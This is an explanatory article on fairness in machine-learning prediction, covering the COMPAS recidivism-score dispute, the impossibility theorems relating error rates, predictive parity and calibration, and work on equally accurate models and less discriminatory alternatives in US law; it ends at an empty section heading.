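# Impossibility results and less discriminatory alternatives in machine-learning fairness research

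## The COMPAS dispute and the measures of fairness behind it

Research on algorithmic fairness asks whether a predictive model produces worse results for some groups of people than for others, and what its developers could do about it. Courts, lenders and employers use such models to estimate who will have a new arrest, repay a loan or do well in a job. Much of the field grew out of a public dispute in 2016 over COMPAS, a score that some US courts use to estimate a defendant's risk of re-arrest. The dispute prompted impossibility results, which are mathematical proofs that a model cannot satisfy several reasonable definitions of fairness at once when groups differ in how often the predicted outcome occurs. Later work examined the many equally accurate models that developers can often build for one task, some of which leave smaller gaps between groups. Such models matter in US discrimination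 law, where a plaintiff can win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative, meaning another practice that serves the same business need but affects groups less unequally.

### What COMPAS is and how ProPublica tested it

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is made by Northpointe, which now trades as equivant. *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), the article that began the dispute, described a product built on 137 questions, some answered by defendants and others filled in by staff from criminal records. The questions did not cover race, but they did cover whether a parent had ever gone to jail and how many of the defendant's friends took drugs. The company later objected in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that most of the 137 items measure a person's needs and play no part in the risk scores. Outsiders cannot easily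 check this because Northpointe has kept the exact formula secret.

Broward County, Florida, adopted the scores in 2008, when the sheriff's office wanted to relieve its crowded jails without building another. Judges there saw the scores when deciding whom to release before trial. Wisconsin used COMPAS at every stage from sentencing to parole. In 2013 a Wisconsin judge cited Eric Loomis's high score while sentencing him to eight years and six months. Loomis argued that this violated his right to due process, but the state's supreme court upheld the use of COMPAS at sentencing in July 2016, as *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recounts. Tim Brennan, who created the score with a colleague, had testified in another Wisconsin case that he did not design it for sentencing.

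ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, obtained the Broward scores through a public-records request and described its analysis in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. The reporters received scores from 2013 and 2014 for 18,610 people and kept the 11,757 whom the county had assessed before trial. They matched these people by name and date of birth to county criminal records running through April 1, 2016. In a random check of 400 cases, they found an error rate of 3.75 percent. They counted someone as a recidivist if police booked the person into jail for a new offense within two years, excluding traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court date. After they removed people with less than two years of information, 7,214 remained, of whom 3,696 were Black and 2,454 were white.

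COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and Northpointe calls 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. The reporters merged medium and high into a "higher risk" category because Northpointe wrote in its user guide that supervision agencies take more interest in both than in low scores.

### The measures, on one table

A model that makes yes-or-no predictions sorts people into four cells. Suppose that it has assessed 100 people from one group, with these invented results:

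| | Model predicts re-arrest | Model predicts no re-arrest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New arrest | 32 (true positives) | 8 (false negatives) | 40 |
| No new arrest | 18 (false positives) | 42 (true negatives) | 60 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The usual measures are all fractions taken from this table:

- The base rate is the share of the group that has the predicted outcome: 40 of 100, or 40 percent.
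- The false positive rate is the share, among people without the outcome, whom the model wrongly predicts to have it: 18 of 60, or 30 percent.
- The false negative rate is the share, among people with the outcome, whom the model wrongly predicts not to have it: 8 of 40, or 20 percent.
- Positive predictive value is the share, among people predicted to have the outcome, who do have it: 32 of 50, or 64 percent.
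- The selection rate is the share of the group who get the thing at stake, such as a job or a loan. If a judge released everyone whom the model did not flag, the selection rate for release would be 50 of 100, or 50 percent.

Overall accuracy here is 74 percent, since the model got 32 plus 42 people right.

These measures are easy to confuse because several of them count the same people. The 18 false positives are 30 percent of the people who had no new arrest and 36 percent of the people whom the model flagged. A statement that the model "wrongly flagged 30 percent" is therefore unclear unless it specifies the group.

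Calibration applies to scores rather than to yes-or-no predictions. A score is calibrated within groups if, in each group, a fraction *v* of the people with score *v* have the outcome. Suppose the model gave a score of 0.64 to the 50 people it flagged and 0.16 to the other 50. The score is calibrated for this group because 32 of the 50 higher scorers (64 percent) had a new arrest, as did 8 of the 50 lower scorers (16 percent). COMPAS scores are ranks from 1 to 10, not probabilities, so analysts have tested the looser condition that a given score corresponds to about the same re-arrest rate in each racial group.

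Most of these numbers can be compared across groups to measure fairness. Error rate balance means that groups have equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates. Predictive parity means that they have equal positive predictive value at a given cutoff. The selection-rate gap is the difference between groups in the share of people selected.

### Finding, reply and answer

On May 23, 2016, Angwin and colleagues reported that COMPAS made different kinds of mistakes about Black and white defendants. Among defendants with no new arrest, 44.9 percent of Black defendants and 23.5 percent of white defendants had a higher-risk label (the false positive rate). Among those with a new arrest, 28.0 percent of Black defendants and 47.7 percent of white defendants had a low-risk label (the false negative rate). The separate score for violent crime had the same pattern.

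In a 37-page report, Northpointe rejected the charge of bias. The company's summary, equivant's *Response to ProPublica*, relies on two claims. The first is predictive parity, meaning that defendants labeled higher-risk were about equally likely to be re-arrested whatever their race. The second is that the scales were equally accurate for Black and white defendants. The company said that the reporters had chosen statistics that did not account for the groups' different base rates, and that even an unbiased score should produce a gap in error rates when one group is re-arrested more often.

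ProPublica had published the counts behind its percentages, and both sides' figures follow from them:

| Measure | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 1,901 of 3,696 (51%) | 966 of 2,454 (39%) |
| False positive rate | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
| False negative rate | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
| Positive predictive value | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |
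| Overall accuracy | 2,359 of 3,696 (64%) | 1,644 of 2,454 (67%) |

ProPublica divided the 805 Black false positives by the number of Black defendants without a new arrest and got 45 percent. Northpointe preferred to divide the same 805 by the number of Black defendants with a higher-risk label, which gives 37 percent. For white defendants the two calculations give 23 percent and 41 percent. The error rate is therefore higher for Black defendants on ProPublica's measure and higher for white defendants on Northpointe's, although nobody has disputed the counts. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) rightly concludes that both sides were correct. Researchers soon proved that no score short of perfect prediction can meet both demands, predictive parity and error rate balance, when base rates differ.

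In its reply of July 29, 2016, ProPublica granted that one would expect more Black defendants to have higher-risk labels, given their higher re-arrest rate, but argued that this left out the defendants' perspective. COMPAS labeled 59 percent of Black defendants higher-risk, while 51 percent of Black defendants were arrested again. For white defendants, the figures were 35 percent and 39 percent. The statistician Andrew Gelman told the reporters that a score might be unbiased for the person passing sentence, yet "from the perspective of a criminal defendant it could be biased." That seems a fair statement of the disagreement, since a judge wants to know how often people with a given score are arrested again, while a defendant who will not be arrested again has more reason to care how often people like him are labeled higher-risk.

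The reply also contained some mistakes. The reporters wrote that 45 percent of Black *higher-risk* defendants were misclassified, but this used the wrong denominator, and the figure for that group is 37 percent. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* relied on likelihood ratios, which divide the share flagged among people with a new arrest by the share flagged among people without one. The ratio was 2.23 for white defendants and 1.61 for Black defendants, from which the reporters inferred that white defendants with higher scores were more likely to reoffend than Black defendants with higher scores. But likelihood ratios leave out the base rate. In ProPublica's own counts, 59 percent of white defendants with higher scores had a new arrest, compared with 63 percent of Black defendants with higher scores.

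In September 2016, Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp published the most detailed outside defense of COMPAS, *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, though they said they were not endorsing COMPAS or the use of risk scores at sentencing. They objected that ProPublica had tested the recidivism scales on people awaiting trial, when Northpointe had developed them for people on probation or parole, and that it had combined three risk categories into two. They also disputed ProPublica's finding that Black defendants were 45 percent more likely to get a higher score after adjustment for age, gender, criminal history and later re-arrest. They argued that this regression wrongly used arrests to predict scores that came earlier, and that a group's higher average score is not a sign of bias if the group also has more arrests.

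Their own test used 5,278 Black and white defendants from ProPublica's data. In the low-risk category, 29 percent of white and 35 percent of Black defendants had a new arrest. The figures were 53 and 56 percent for medium risk, and 73 and 75 percent for high risk. A randomly chosen person with a new arrest had a higher score than a randomly chosen person without one 69 percent of the time among white defendants and 70 percent of the time among Black defendants. This is good evidence that a COMPAS score meant roughly the same thing for both races, at least for arrests of any kind. The rates for violent arrests were less similar, and Black defendants had the higher rate in every category (47 percent against 38 percent in the high-risk category).

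Flores and colleagues also found the disparity that ProPublica had reported. With ProPublica's cutoff, they got false positive rates of 42 percent for Black defendants and 22 percent for white defendants. When they counted only the high-risk category as a prediction of re-arrest, the rates fell to 14 and 5 percent, but the ratio between them grew.

### Arrests, and a mistake in the data

All of these figures count arrests, which are an imperfect sign of crime. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) points out that two people equally likely to commit a new offense may not be equally likely to be arrested again. The problem is best documented for drug and traffic offenses, where police have wide discretion and racial minorities face a higher risk of arrest. ProPublica's main outcome included minor offenses of this sort, such as driving with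 an expired license.

Researchers have often used violent arrests as a cleaner measure. Fogliato and colleagues tested that idea on about 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 states reported to the FBI between 2007 and 2016. Within states, police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates for murder and rape. For robbery and assault, they generally arrested white offenders more often, largely because arrest rates were lower in places with larger shares of Black offenders. Florida was not among the 16 states, so the study provides no correction for Broward County, but it suggests that the bias can run in either direction, depending on the offense and the place. A score could therefore look fair as a predictor of arrest and be unfair as a predictor of crime, or the reverse, and neither ProPublica nor Northpointe had data that could settle the question. *The Overstated Cost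 of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) blames the human decision to use re-arrest as a stand-in for reoffending.

The other weakness is a plain error in how ProPublica built its two-year sample. No one reported it in print until Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, plotted the dates when defendants received their scores. Defendants scored after April 1, 2014, could not have had two full years of follow-up before the records ended. ProPublica dropped those with no new arrest but kept those with one. This left 998 extra recidivists in the data, and removing them lowers the overall base rate from 45.1 to 36.2 percent.

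The correction matters more for Northpointe's figures than for ProPublica's. False positive rates do not change, since they involve only people without a new arrest, and false negative rates barely change. Positive predictive value drops from 63 to 55 percent for Black defendants and from 59 to 49 percent for white defendants, so the evidence for predictive parity is slightly weaker. The base rates fall to 43 and 30 percent, but the gap between them is about as wide as before. Barenstein notes that Northpointe and Flores and colleagues both reused the data without noticing the problem. Dozens of later papers tested new fairness methods on the same files. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) gives as another reason for caution Northpointe's claim that the files lack several of the risk factors COMPAS uses.

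### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

US discrimination law starts from somewhat different questions. Disparate treatment is discrimination that is intentional or that explicitly uses a protected trait such as race. Disparate impact is an unjustified or avoidable unequal effect of a rule that is neutral on its face. The Supreme Court recognized disparate impact in employment in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), and Congress later wrote it into statute (JURIST, *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies*, 2026). *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* (Knappenberger, 2026) describes the traditional order of proof, which the Justice Department now wants to narrow. The plaintiff first shows that a specific policy causes a significant statistical disparity. The employer must then show business necessity, meaning that the policy serves a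 legitimate business purpose. If the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative exists. The COMPAS dispute was an argument between journalists, a company and researchers rather than a disparate-impact case, and Loomis's court challenge rested on due process. Disparate-impact cases also usually depend on selection rates, not on the error rates and predictive values that divided ProPublica and Northpointe. In *Griggs*, diploma and test requirements disqualified Black applicants at a substantially higher rate than white applicants and were not significantly related to job performance (*The Roots of Disparate Impact*).

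## Why the measures cannot all be satisfied at once

Two proofs show why a score generally cannot satisfy both Northpointe's and ProPublica's measures of fairness when the groups have different base rates. Both proofs, one for yes-or-no labels and one for scores, use only simple algebra.

### The arithmetic of a yes-or-no label

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) works from the four cells of the prediction table. For a group of *n* people with base rate *p*, FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates, and PPV is the positive predictive value.

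- There are *pn* people with the outcome. The model flags all of them except the false negatives, which leaves *pn*(1 − FNR) true positives.
- A fraction PPV of the flagged people have the outcome and the rest do not, so there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives for every true positive.
- Dividing the number of false positives by the (1 − *p*)*n* people without the outcome gives the false positive rate:

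FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

For the invented group of 100 people used earlier, the formula gives a false positive rate of 0.4/0.6 × 0.36/0.64 × 0.8, or 30 percent, which matches the count of 18 out of 60.

In ProPublica's data, the base rates were 51 percent for Black defendants and 39 percent for white defendants. If a model has a positive predictive value of 0.60 and a false negative rate of 0.35 for both groups, only the first factor differs between them. It is 0.51/0.49 for Black defendants and 0.39/0.61 for white defendants, so the false positive rates must be about 45 percent and 28 percent. This calculation does not depend on how the model works, so no redesign can close the gap while the base rates, positive predictive values and false negative rates stay the same. The false positive rates that ProPublica reported, 45 and 23 percent, were further apart, mainly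 because the false negative rates also differed.

An imperfect model can meet both demands in only one case, when everyone it flags has the outcome. PPV is then 1, the middle factor is zero, and both groups have a false positive rate of zero whatever their base rates. The groups can also have the same false negative rate, even if the model misses many people who have the outcome. This exception is of little use in predicting arrests, since nobody can identify defendants who are certain to be arrested again.

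### Scores and the two lines

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that estimate a probability. They considered three conditions:

- Calibration within groups, as defined earlier.
- Balance for the negative class: people without the outcome have the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the positive class: people with the outcome have the same average score in both groups.

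The two balance conditions extend the idea of equal error rates from labels to scores.

Calibration fixes each group's average score. If 30 percent of the people with a score of 0.3 have the outcome, and so on for every score, then the scores in a group add up to the number of people in it who have the outcome. The average score therefore equals the base rate, μ. That average also has two parts. A share 1 − μ of the group does not have the outcome and has some average score *x*, while a share μ has the outcome and has some average score *y*. So in each group

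(1 − μ)*x* + μ*y* = μ

The balance conditions require *x* and *y* to be the same in both groups, so one pair of values must satisfy both groups' equations. With base rates of 0.5 and 0.4, the equations are 0.5*x* + 0.5*y* = 0.5 and 0.6*x* + 0.4*y* = 0.4, and their only solution is *x* = 0, *y* = 1. Since scores run from 0 to 1, these averages are possible only if everyone without the outcome has a score of exactly 0 and everyone with it has a score of exactly 1, which is perfect prediction. If the base rates are equal, the two equations are the same and other solutions exist, such as giving everyone the base rate as a score.

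The theorem also has an approximate version. If all three conditions hold to within a relative error of ε, then either the base rates differ by no more than *f*(ε), or people with the outcome have an average score of at least 1 − *f*(ε) in both groups. *f*(ε) shrinks to zero as ε does, but slowly. In the proof, it is √ε multiplied by the larger of 1 and 3√ε + 3/4, which is about 0.11 for a tolerance of 1 percent and 0.32 for a tolerance of 5 percent. The base rates in the COMPAS dispute, 51 and 39 percent, differ by only 0.12, so the theorem does not rule out meeting all three conditions for those groups at a tolerance of 5 percent.

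The exact result applies to human judges as well as software. The proof defines a score as any rule that sorts people into bins by what is known about them and assigns a probability to each bin. A judge who estimates risk from a case file follows such a rule, even if informally, so replacing COMPAS with unaided judgment would not remove the conflict.

Requiring equal selection rates creates further conflicts. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) gives a short proof that when base rates differ, an informative but imperfect score can satisfy at most one of three conditions. The first is that scores have the same distribution in both groups, the second is that they have the same distribution in both groups among people with the same outcome, and the third is that each score implies the same probability of the outcome in both groups. The first and third conflict for a calibrated score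 because its average in each group equals that group's base rate, so the distributions must differ. For a yes-or-no outcome, equal selection rates and equal error rates are compatible only if the model flags people with and without the outcome equally often, which makes its predictions uninformative about the outcome.

### What unequal error rates do to defendants

Chouldechova went on to ask who bears the cost when a score has predictive parity and unequal error rates. She considered a simple rule under which high-risk defendants get the maximum penalty that the guidelines allow and everyone else gets the minimum. (Her preprint prints the two cases in reverse, but the proof has them the right way round.) Among people who do not reoffend, only the false positives get the maximum. The extra average penalty for the group with more of them is therefore

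(maximum − minimum) × (difference in false positive rates)

If the maximum penalty is a year longer than the minimum, ProPublica's false positive rates imply that, among defendants with no new arrest, Black defendants would get about two and a half months more on average than white defendants. Among defendants with a new arrest, the average difference is that one year multiplied by the gap in false negative rates, so Black defendants would again get over two months more.

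She then applied Pennsylvania's sentencing ranges to the Broward County defendants, using both this rule and a gentler one in which the sentence rises with each point of the score. Under both rules, Black defendants got longer average sentences, whether or not they had a new arrest, except in the most serious charge category, which had too few cases to tell. Criminal history explains only part of the gap in risk labels. Among defendants with no new arrest, the odds of a higher-risk label were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants, and 1.7 times as high after she adjusted for age, sex, prior record and seriousness of the charge.

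Chouldechova calls this difference in penalties "disparate impact," but it is not the legal test of that name. The analysis assumes that a high-risk label hurts the person who gets it. Some probation services use risk scores to decide who should get help, in which case a false positive may benefit the person.

A developer who cannot equalize all three quantities can let any one of them differ:

- **Unequal false negative rates.** Suppose the positive predictive value for Black defendants is held at the white figure of 59 percent. Lowering their false positive rate to the white level would then push their false negative rate from 28 percent to about 70 percent, so the score would miss most of the Black defendants who go on to be arrested.
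- **Unequal false positive rates.** With the same predictive value and the white false negative rate of 48 percent, the false positive rate for Black defendants would be about 38 percent, against 23 percent for white defendants.
- **Unequal predictive values.** If Black defendants had both of the white error rates, their positive predictive value would have to be about 70 percent, against 59 percent.

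Chouldechova thought the last option might be best in some cases, because the other two can narrow the penalty gap among people who do not reoffend while widening it among those who do, or the reverse. One way to implement it is to use a different cutoff for each race, but this raises the problem of disparate treatment.

### Whether only calibration matters

These choices would be less troubling if most of the measures had little to do with fairness. That is roughly the position of Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, a philosopher who examined eleven proposed criteria and argued that only calibration within groups is a plausible requirement. His argument rests on an imaginary case. Each person gets a coin at random, labeled with its true chance of landing heads, and then goes at random to one of two rooms. An algorithm reads the label, reports it as the person's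 score, and predicts heads if the score is above 0.5. No algorithm could predict better, and this one pays no attention to rooms. Suppose that the coins land exactly as often as their labels suggest:

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins (chance of heads) | 12 at 0.75, 8 at 0.125 | 10 at 0.6, 10 at 0.4 |
| Base rate of heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| False positive rate | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
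| False negative rate | 1 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Positive predictive value | 9 of 12 | 6 of 10 |
| Average score, heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Average score, tails | 0.31 | 0.48 |

Every criterion except calibration fails, yet the algorithm does not seem to have wronged anyone in Room B. It makes more mistakes there because more of the coins have close to even odds. The impossibility theorems do not explain these failures, because the base rates are equal and all of Kleinberg and colleagues' conditions can therefore be satisfied together. Here, however, satisfying them would require discarding some of the information on the labels.

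The example counts against both sides of the COMPAS dispute, because it violates both equal error rates and predictive parity, the measure Northpointe relied on. Even a calibrated score can fail predictive parity at a given cutoff if, among people above the cutoff, one group's scores are higher on average than the other's.

Hedden limits what he concludes from this. The rooms in his example have no history of oppression and do not affect how coins land, whereas race can affect both people's circumstances and the records that a score uses. He accepts that unequal error rates may be evidence of unfairness, and he does not think that calibration is enough for fairness. In ProPublica's data, scores of 0.51 for every Black defendant and 0.39 for every white defendant would be perfectly calibrated for both groups, but a cutoff of 0.5 would then sort people by race alone. In a talk abstract titled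 *Measuring Fraud and Fairness*, the statistician Sharad Goel likewise wrote that calibration does little to guarantee equitable decisions, though he also warned that forcing error rates to be equal can harm the groups it is meant to protect.

Other philosophers doubt that calibration deserves its special place. In *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, Lippert-Rasmussen argues that we do not treat a lack of calibration as unfair bias in ordinary hiring, and that it is hard to see why algorithms should be different. Another problem is that everyone belongs to many groups, so a score that means the same for Black and white defendants may mean something different for young Black women. Only a perfect predictor is calibrated for every group that one could define. In *People are not coins*, Hertweck (2023) summarized for her co-authors a direct reply to Hedden, which holds that morally distinct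 types of predictions need different fairness constraints.

In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), the legal scholar Deborah Hellman made the best-known case for looking at error rates. She argued that predictive parity concerns what a judge should believe about a person with a given score, while fairness is mostly about how to treat that person. She proposed comparing the ratio of false positives to false negatives in each group, because it shows which kind of mistake a group tends to suffer. In ProPublica's data, the false positive rate was 1.6 times the false negative rate for Black defendants and about half the false negative rate for white defendants. Hellman sees such a difference as a reason to suspect that the data are biased or that the score is compounding an earlier injustice, but not as unfair in itself.

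Hedden and Hellman both treat a gap in error rates as possible evidence of unfairness, but not as proof. Their main disagreement is over calibration, which Hedden thinks may be a requirement of fairness and Hellman thinks is mostly about belief. Hellman's view seems stronger where a score leads directly to detention, because a defendant can be wrongly detained even when the score is perfectly calibrated. But Hedden's example is a good reason not to infer bias from a gap in error rates without asking what produced it.

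Smola and Smola make the broader claim that no finite list of criteria can certify a model as fair. Each criterion in their framework compares an average across two groups, and two groups can match on any finite number of averages and still differ in some other way. The mathematics is sound, but the standard is very demanding. Any difference between the groups' data violates some criterion, so Hedden's two rooms would also fail.

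### How close a model can come

The theorems require exact equality, which few courts or lenders would insist on. Chouldechova relaxed this requirement and plotted the pairs of error rates possible for Black defendants when their positive predictive value stayed within 5, 10 or 12.5 percentage points of that for white defendants. She found a large region of possible pairs even at small tolerances. However, giving Black defendants the same error rates as white defendants requires a gap in predictive value of about 11 points, which only the widest tolerance allows.

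In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) allowed small differences in all three quantities and first counted the combinations of rates that were mathematically possible. With a tolerance of 5 percentage points, they found many combinations for groups whose base rates differed by less than 20 points, and the most when both base rates were near 50 percent.

They then tested five real datasets on outcomes such as school tests, loans, diabetes and employment, using 32 pairings of an outcome with a trait such as sex or race. For each pairing, an optimization program searched for a set of people to select that would keep the groups close on positive predictive value and both error rates, with 30 percent of the selections being mistakes. It found such a set for at least some selection sizes in 29 of the 32 pairings. One failure involved a German exam, where 27 percent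 of rural students and 9 percent of urban students had the positive outcome. The program succeeded on a travel-time outcome with a larger gap, 21 points between racial groups, but with base rates closer to 50 percent.

This is weaker evidence than it sounds because the program used the true outcomes to choose people, and a real model would not have them. Bell and colleagues note that any set of people chosen this way corresponds to some model, even if that model only looks up each person's row in the data, but they leave open how to find a usable one. Their experiment shows that near-equality is often mathematically possible, but not that a developer could achieve it using ordinary features.

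In ProPublica's data, a solution is only just possible if the white defendants' rates stay the same and each measure can differ by up to 5 percentage points between the groups. Black defendants would need a false positive rate of about 28 percent, a false negative rate of about 52 percent and a positive predictive value of about 64 percent. Overall accuracy for Black defendants would fall from 64 to 59 percent. Other solutions would be possible if the white defendants' rates changed too.

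Some researchers have instead applied the measures to different things or weakened one of them. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (Elzayn and Goldin, 2026) cites Reich and Vijaykumar, who showed that a score can be calibrated within groups while the yes-or-no decisions based on it have equal error rates. This does not contradict Chouldechova's result, because the decisions will then generally lack predictive parity. *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms* (Nielsen and Stewart, 2024) replaces calibration with a weaker condition called Spanning, which can hold alongside equal error rates in nontrivial cases.

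*Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) drops the assumption that people behave the same way whatever rule they face. If a rule changes how many people in each group comply with the law, error rate balance and predictive parity can hold together, even when the groups face different costs of compliance. Chouldechova's identity still applies, so outside the exceptional cases the rule must make the groups' base rates equal. This possibility may interest policymakers, but it offers little help to someone fitting a model to past arrests.

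Elzayn and Goldin also give the clearest account of why near-equality is easier for accurate models. Their result applies to any score that is calibrated for the population as a whole, though not necessarily within each group. They add up the differences between groups in what a score means and the differences in the average scores of people with the same outcome, giving more weight to places where both groups are well represented. For a yes-or-no outcome, the total must equal

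(mean squared error) × (group's share of people with the outcome − its share of people without it)

Mean squared error is the average squared difference between the score and the outcome, coded as 1 or 0. The first factor is zero for a perfect predictor, and the second is zero when base rates are equal, so the formula contains the theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues as a special case. When neither factor is zero, the formula gives the amount of unfairness that a developer has to allocate among these measures.

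The formula also works for labels if each label is replaced by the overall re-arrest rate of the people who have it. In ProPublica's counts, the mean squared error is 0.226, and Black defendants were 66 percent of the people with a new arrest and 55 percent of those without one, which gives a total of about 0.026. Unequal error rates account for 56 percent of this total. The other 44 percent comes from differences in how reliable the labels were, especially the low-risk label, which was more often followed by a new arrest for Black defendants.

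When Elzayn and Goldin applied standard fairness methods to the COMPAS data, these tended to reduce one kind of unfairness while increasing another, and the total grew when accuracy fell. Better predictions reduce the total, but gaps in opposite directions can cancel out, so a small total does not guarantee that each gap is small. The total also excludes the selection-rate gap, so two models with the same mean squared error can still select the groups at quite different rates.

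## Equally accurate models with smaller gaps between groups

The impossibility theorems concern conflicts between fairness measures. A lender may have a narrower question, which is whether another model could predict repayment just as well with a smaller selection-rate gap. Suppose that groups A and B each have 100 loan applicants, of whom 60 in group A and 50 in group B would repay. The lender has three models, each of which approves 110 people:

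| | Approved in A (repayers + non-repayers) | Approved in B (repayers + non-repayers) | Selection-rate gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 70 (55 + 15) | 40 (35 + 5) | 30 points |
| Model 2 | 60 (50 + 10) | 50 (40 + 10) | 10 points |
| Model 3 | 55 (47 + 8) | 55 (43 + 12) | 0 points |

Each model approves 90 repayers and rejects 70 non-repayers, so all three classify 160 of the 200 applicants correctly, or 80 percent. They also produce the same number of loans and defaults. The gaps differ because the models misclassify different people. Model 3 has no selection-rate gap, but it approves 78 percent of the repayers in group A and 86 percent of those in group B. Model 2 comes closer to error rate balance.

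### Why equally accurate models disagree

*Model Multiplicity* (Black, Raghavan and Barocas, 2022) defines model multiplicity as the existence of several models that have equivalent accuracy on one task but differ in how they work or what they predict. Accuracy counts as equivalent if the difference does not matter in practice, such as 97.8989 percent against 97.8990 percent.

Two models can make identical predictions for everyone and still work differently. Black and colleagues cite two such credit-scoring models, where the explanation for one pointed to gender and the explanation for the other to income and tax payments. Removing an objectionable feature may therefore leave the same people rejected. A developer who wanted to preserve a disparity could even look for a respectable set of features that reproduces it.

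Two models can have different selection-rate gaps only if their predictions differ. These differences arise from ordinary choices, such as which features to use, which records to train on, what type of model to fit and which random numbers to start from. Two models that are each wrong about 20 percent of people can disagree about up to 40 percent of them, if they are never wrong about the same person. In the loan example, models 1 and 3 must disagree about at least 30 of the 200 applicants and could disagree about as many as 80.

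These disagreements disappear as models approach the best possible predictions. The available information about an applicant supports one best prediction, unless the chances are exactly even, so models that nearly always make the best prediction must nearly always agree. But most real models are far from this ideal, and Black and colleagues explain why greater accuracy can then bring more disagreement. They divide error into three parts. Noise is error that no model could remove using the available data. Bias is error that arises when the majority prediction of many models trained in the same way differs from the best one. The rest comes from variance, which is how often a single trained model departs from that majority prediction.

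A complex model, such as a neural network, can fit finer patterns than a simple linear rule, which lowers its bias. Its predictions also depend more on the particular records and random numbers used in training, which raises its variance. Black and colleagues prove that the average disagreement between two such models is between half and twice the variance. If bias falls by enough to outweigh the rise in variance, the models can become more accurate even as they disagree more. More training data should reduce the disagreement by lowering the variance.

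A developer who keeps whichever model is most accurate therefore leaves fairness to chance. Nothing in that procedure favors model 3 over model 1.

### Justifying a rejection

This flexibility also makes rejections harder to justify. If the lender switches from model 1 to model 3, it rejects at least eight repayers in group A whom model 1 would have approved. If they asked why the lender did not use model 1, it could not cite accuracy, because the two models are equally accurate. Black and colleagues mention a study of 500,000 credit files in which 29 percent of consumers had scores that differed by at least 50 points between the three credit bureaus. The legal scholars Danielle Citron and Frank Pasquale took this as evidence that many of the assessments were arbitrary.

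Other legal scholars are less troubled. Pauline Kim argues that nobody is entitled to have a lender choose one model over an equally accurate one, so an applicant who loses out when the lender picks the fairer model has not lost anything they were owed. Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman think that arbitrariness is a problem only when many lenders rely on the same model and therefore reject the same people. On that view, multiplicity is partly a benefit, because one lender may approve a person whom another rejects.

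Black and colleagues propose that developers write a "meta-rule" stating what they require of a model besides accuracy, and why. A lender's meta-rule might require accuracy above 95 percent, features drawn only from recent banking activity, and similar true positive rates across groups. If several models qualify, the developer could use their majority vote or pick one at random, either for each decision or once for everyone. A majority vote suits a government agency that has to be consistent. Separate random picks may suit private lenders because they reduce the chance that every lender will reject the same applicant. A meta-rule gives the lender a reason to prefer model 3, but the eight repayers in group A would still have to accept something like Kim's argument.

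### How small the gap could be

Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, worked out when differing base rates force a lender to choose between performance and equal selection rates. They measured performance by utility, which in lending is the share of repayers approved minus λ times the share of non-repayers approved, where λ reflects how costly bad loans are. With λ = 1, each of the three models has a utility of 90/110 − 20/90, or 0.596.

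For any model whose utility is no higher than a threshold *U*\*, there is an alternative with no selection-rate gap and at least the same utility. For a model above the threshold, no such alternative exists. If group 1 has the higher base rate, the threshold is

*U*\* = 1 − min(*n*₁/*n*₊, λ*n*₂/*n*₋) × (*BR*₁ − *BR*₂)

Here *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the sizes of the groups, *n*₊ and *n*₋ are the numbers of people who would and would not repay, and *BR*₁ and *BR*₂ are the base rates. In the loan example, the threshold is 1 − min(100/110, 100/90) × 0.1, or 0.909.

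The proof starts from a perfect model, which has a utility of 1 and would approve 60 people in group A and 50 in group B, a gap of 10 points. The lender could close this gap by rejecting ten repayers in group A, which lowers utility by 10/110, or by approving ten non-repayers in group B, which lowers it by 10/90. Rejecting the repayers loses less and leaves a utility of 0.909. The resulting rule is 95 percent accurate, so the conflict does not affect a lender whose models are 80 percent accurate. Even above a utility of 0.909, the lender can narrow the gap. A model with a utility of 0.95 could have a gap of about 4.5 points.

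The theorem shows that unequal base rates alone don't make a selection-rate gap unavoidable, but not that a lender could build the better model. To reject exactly ten repayers in group A, and no other repayers, the lender would have to know who will repay. Laufer and colleagues warn against assuming that zero-gap models are always available or easy to find, and a model limited to the features on a loan application may not come close to the theoretical best.

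Finding the best alternative can also be computationally hard, even for a firm with complete information about its population. People who look identical in the data must get the same decision, so the firm has to choose which types of people to approve. Each type raises or lowers the gap by some amount. Laufer and colleagues show that making these amounts cancel out is at least as hard as the subset-sum problem, which is to find numbers on a list that add up to zero. No known method solves every large case of that problem quickly. But if a model's gap exceeds the smallest possible gap by more than a chosen margin, their approximation method will find a better model in a reasonable time. This result also assumes complete information, so a firm that fails to find a large improvement can't blame the difficulty of the computation, though it could still blame a lack of information.

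### What counts as a less discriminatory algorithm

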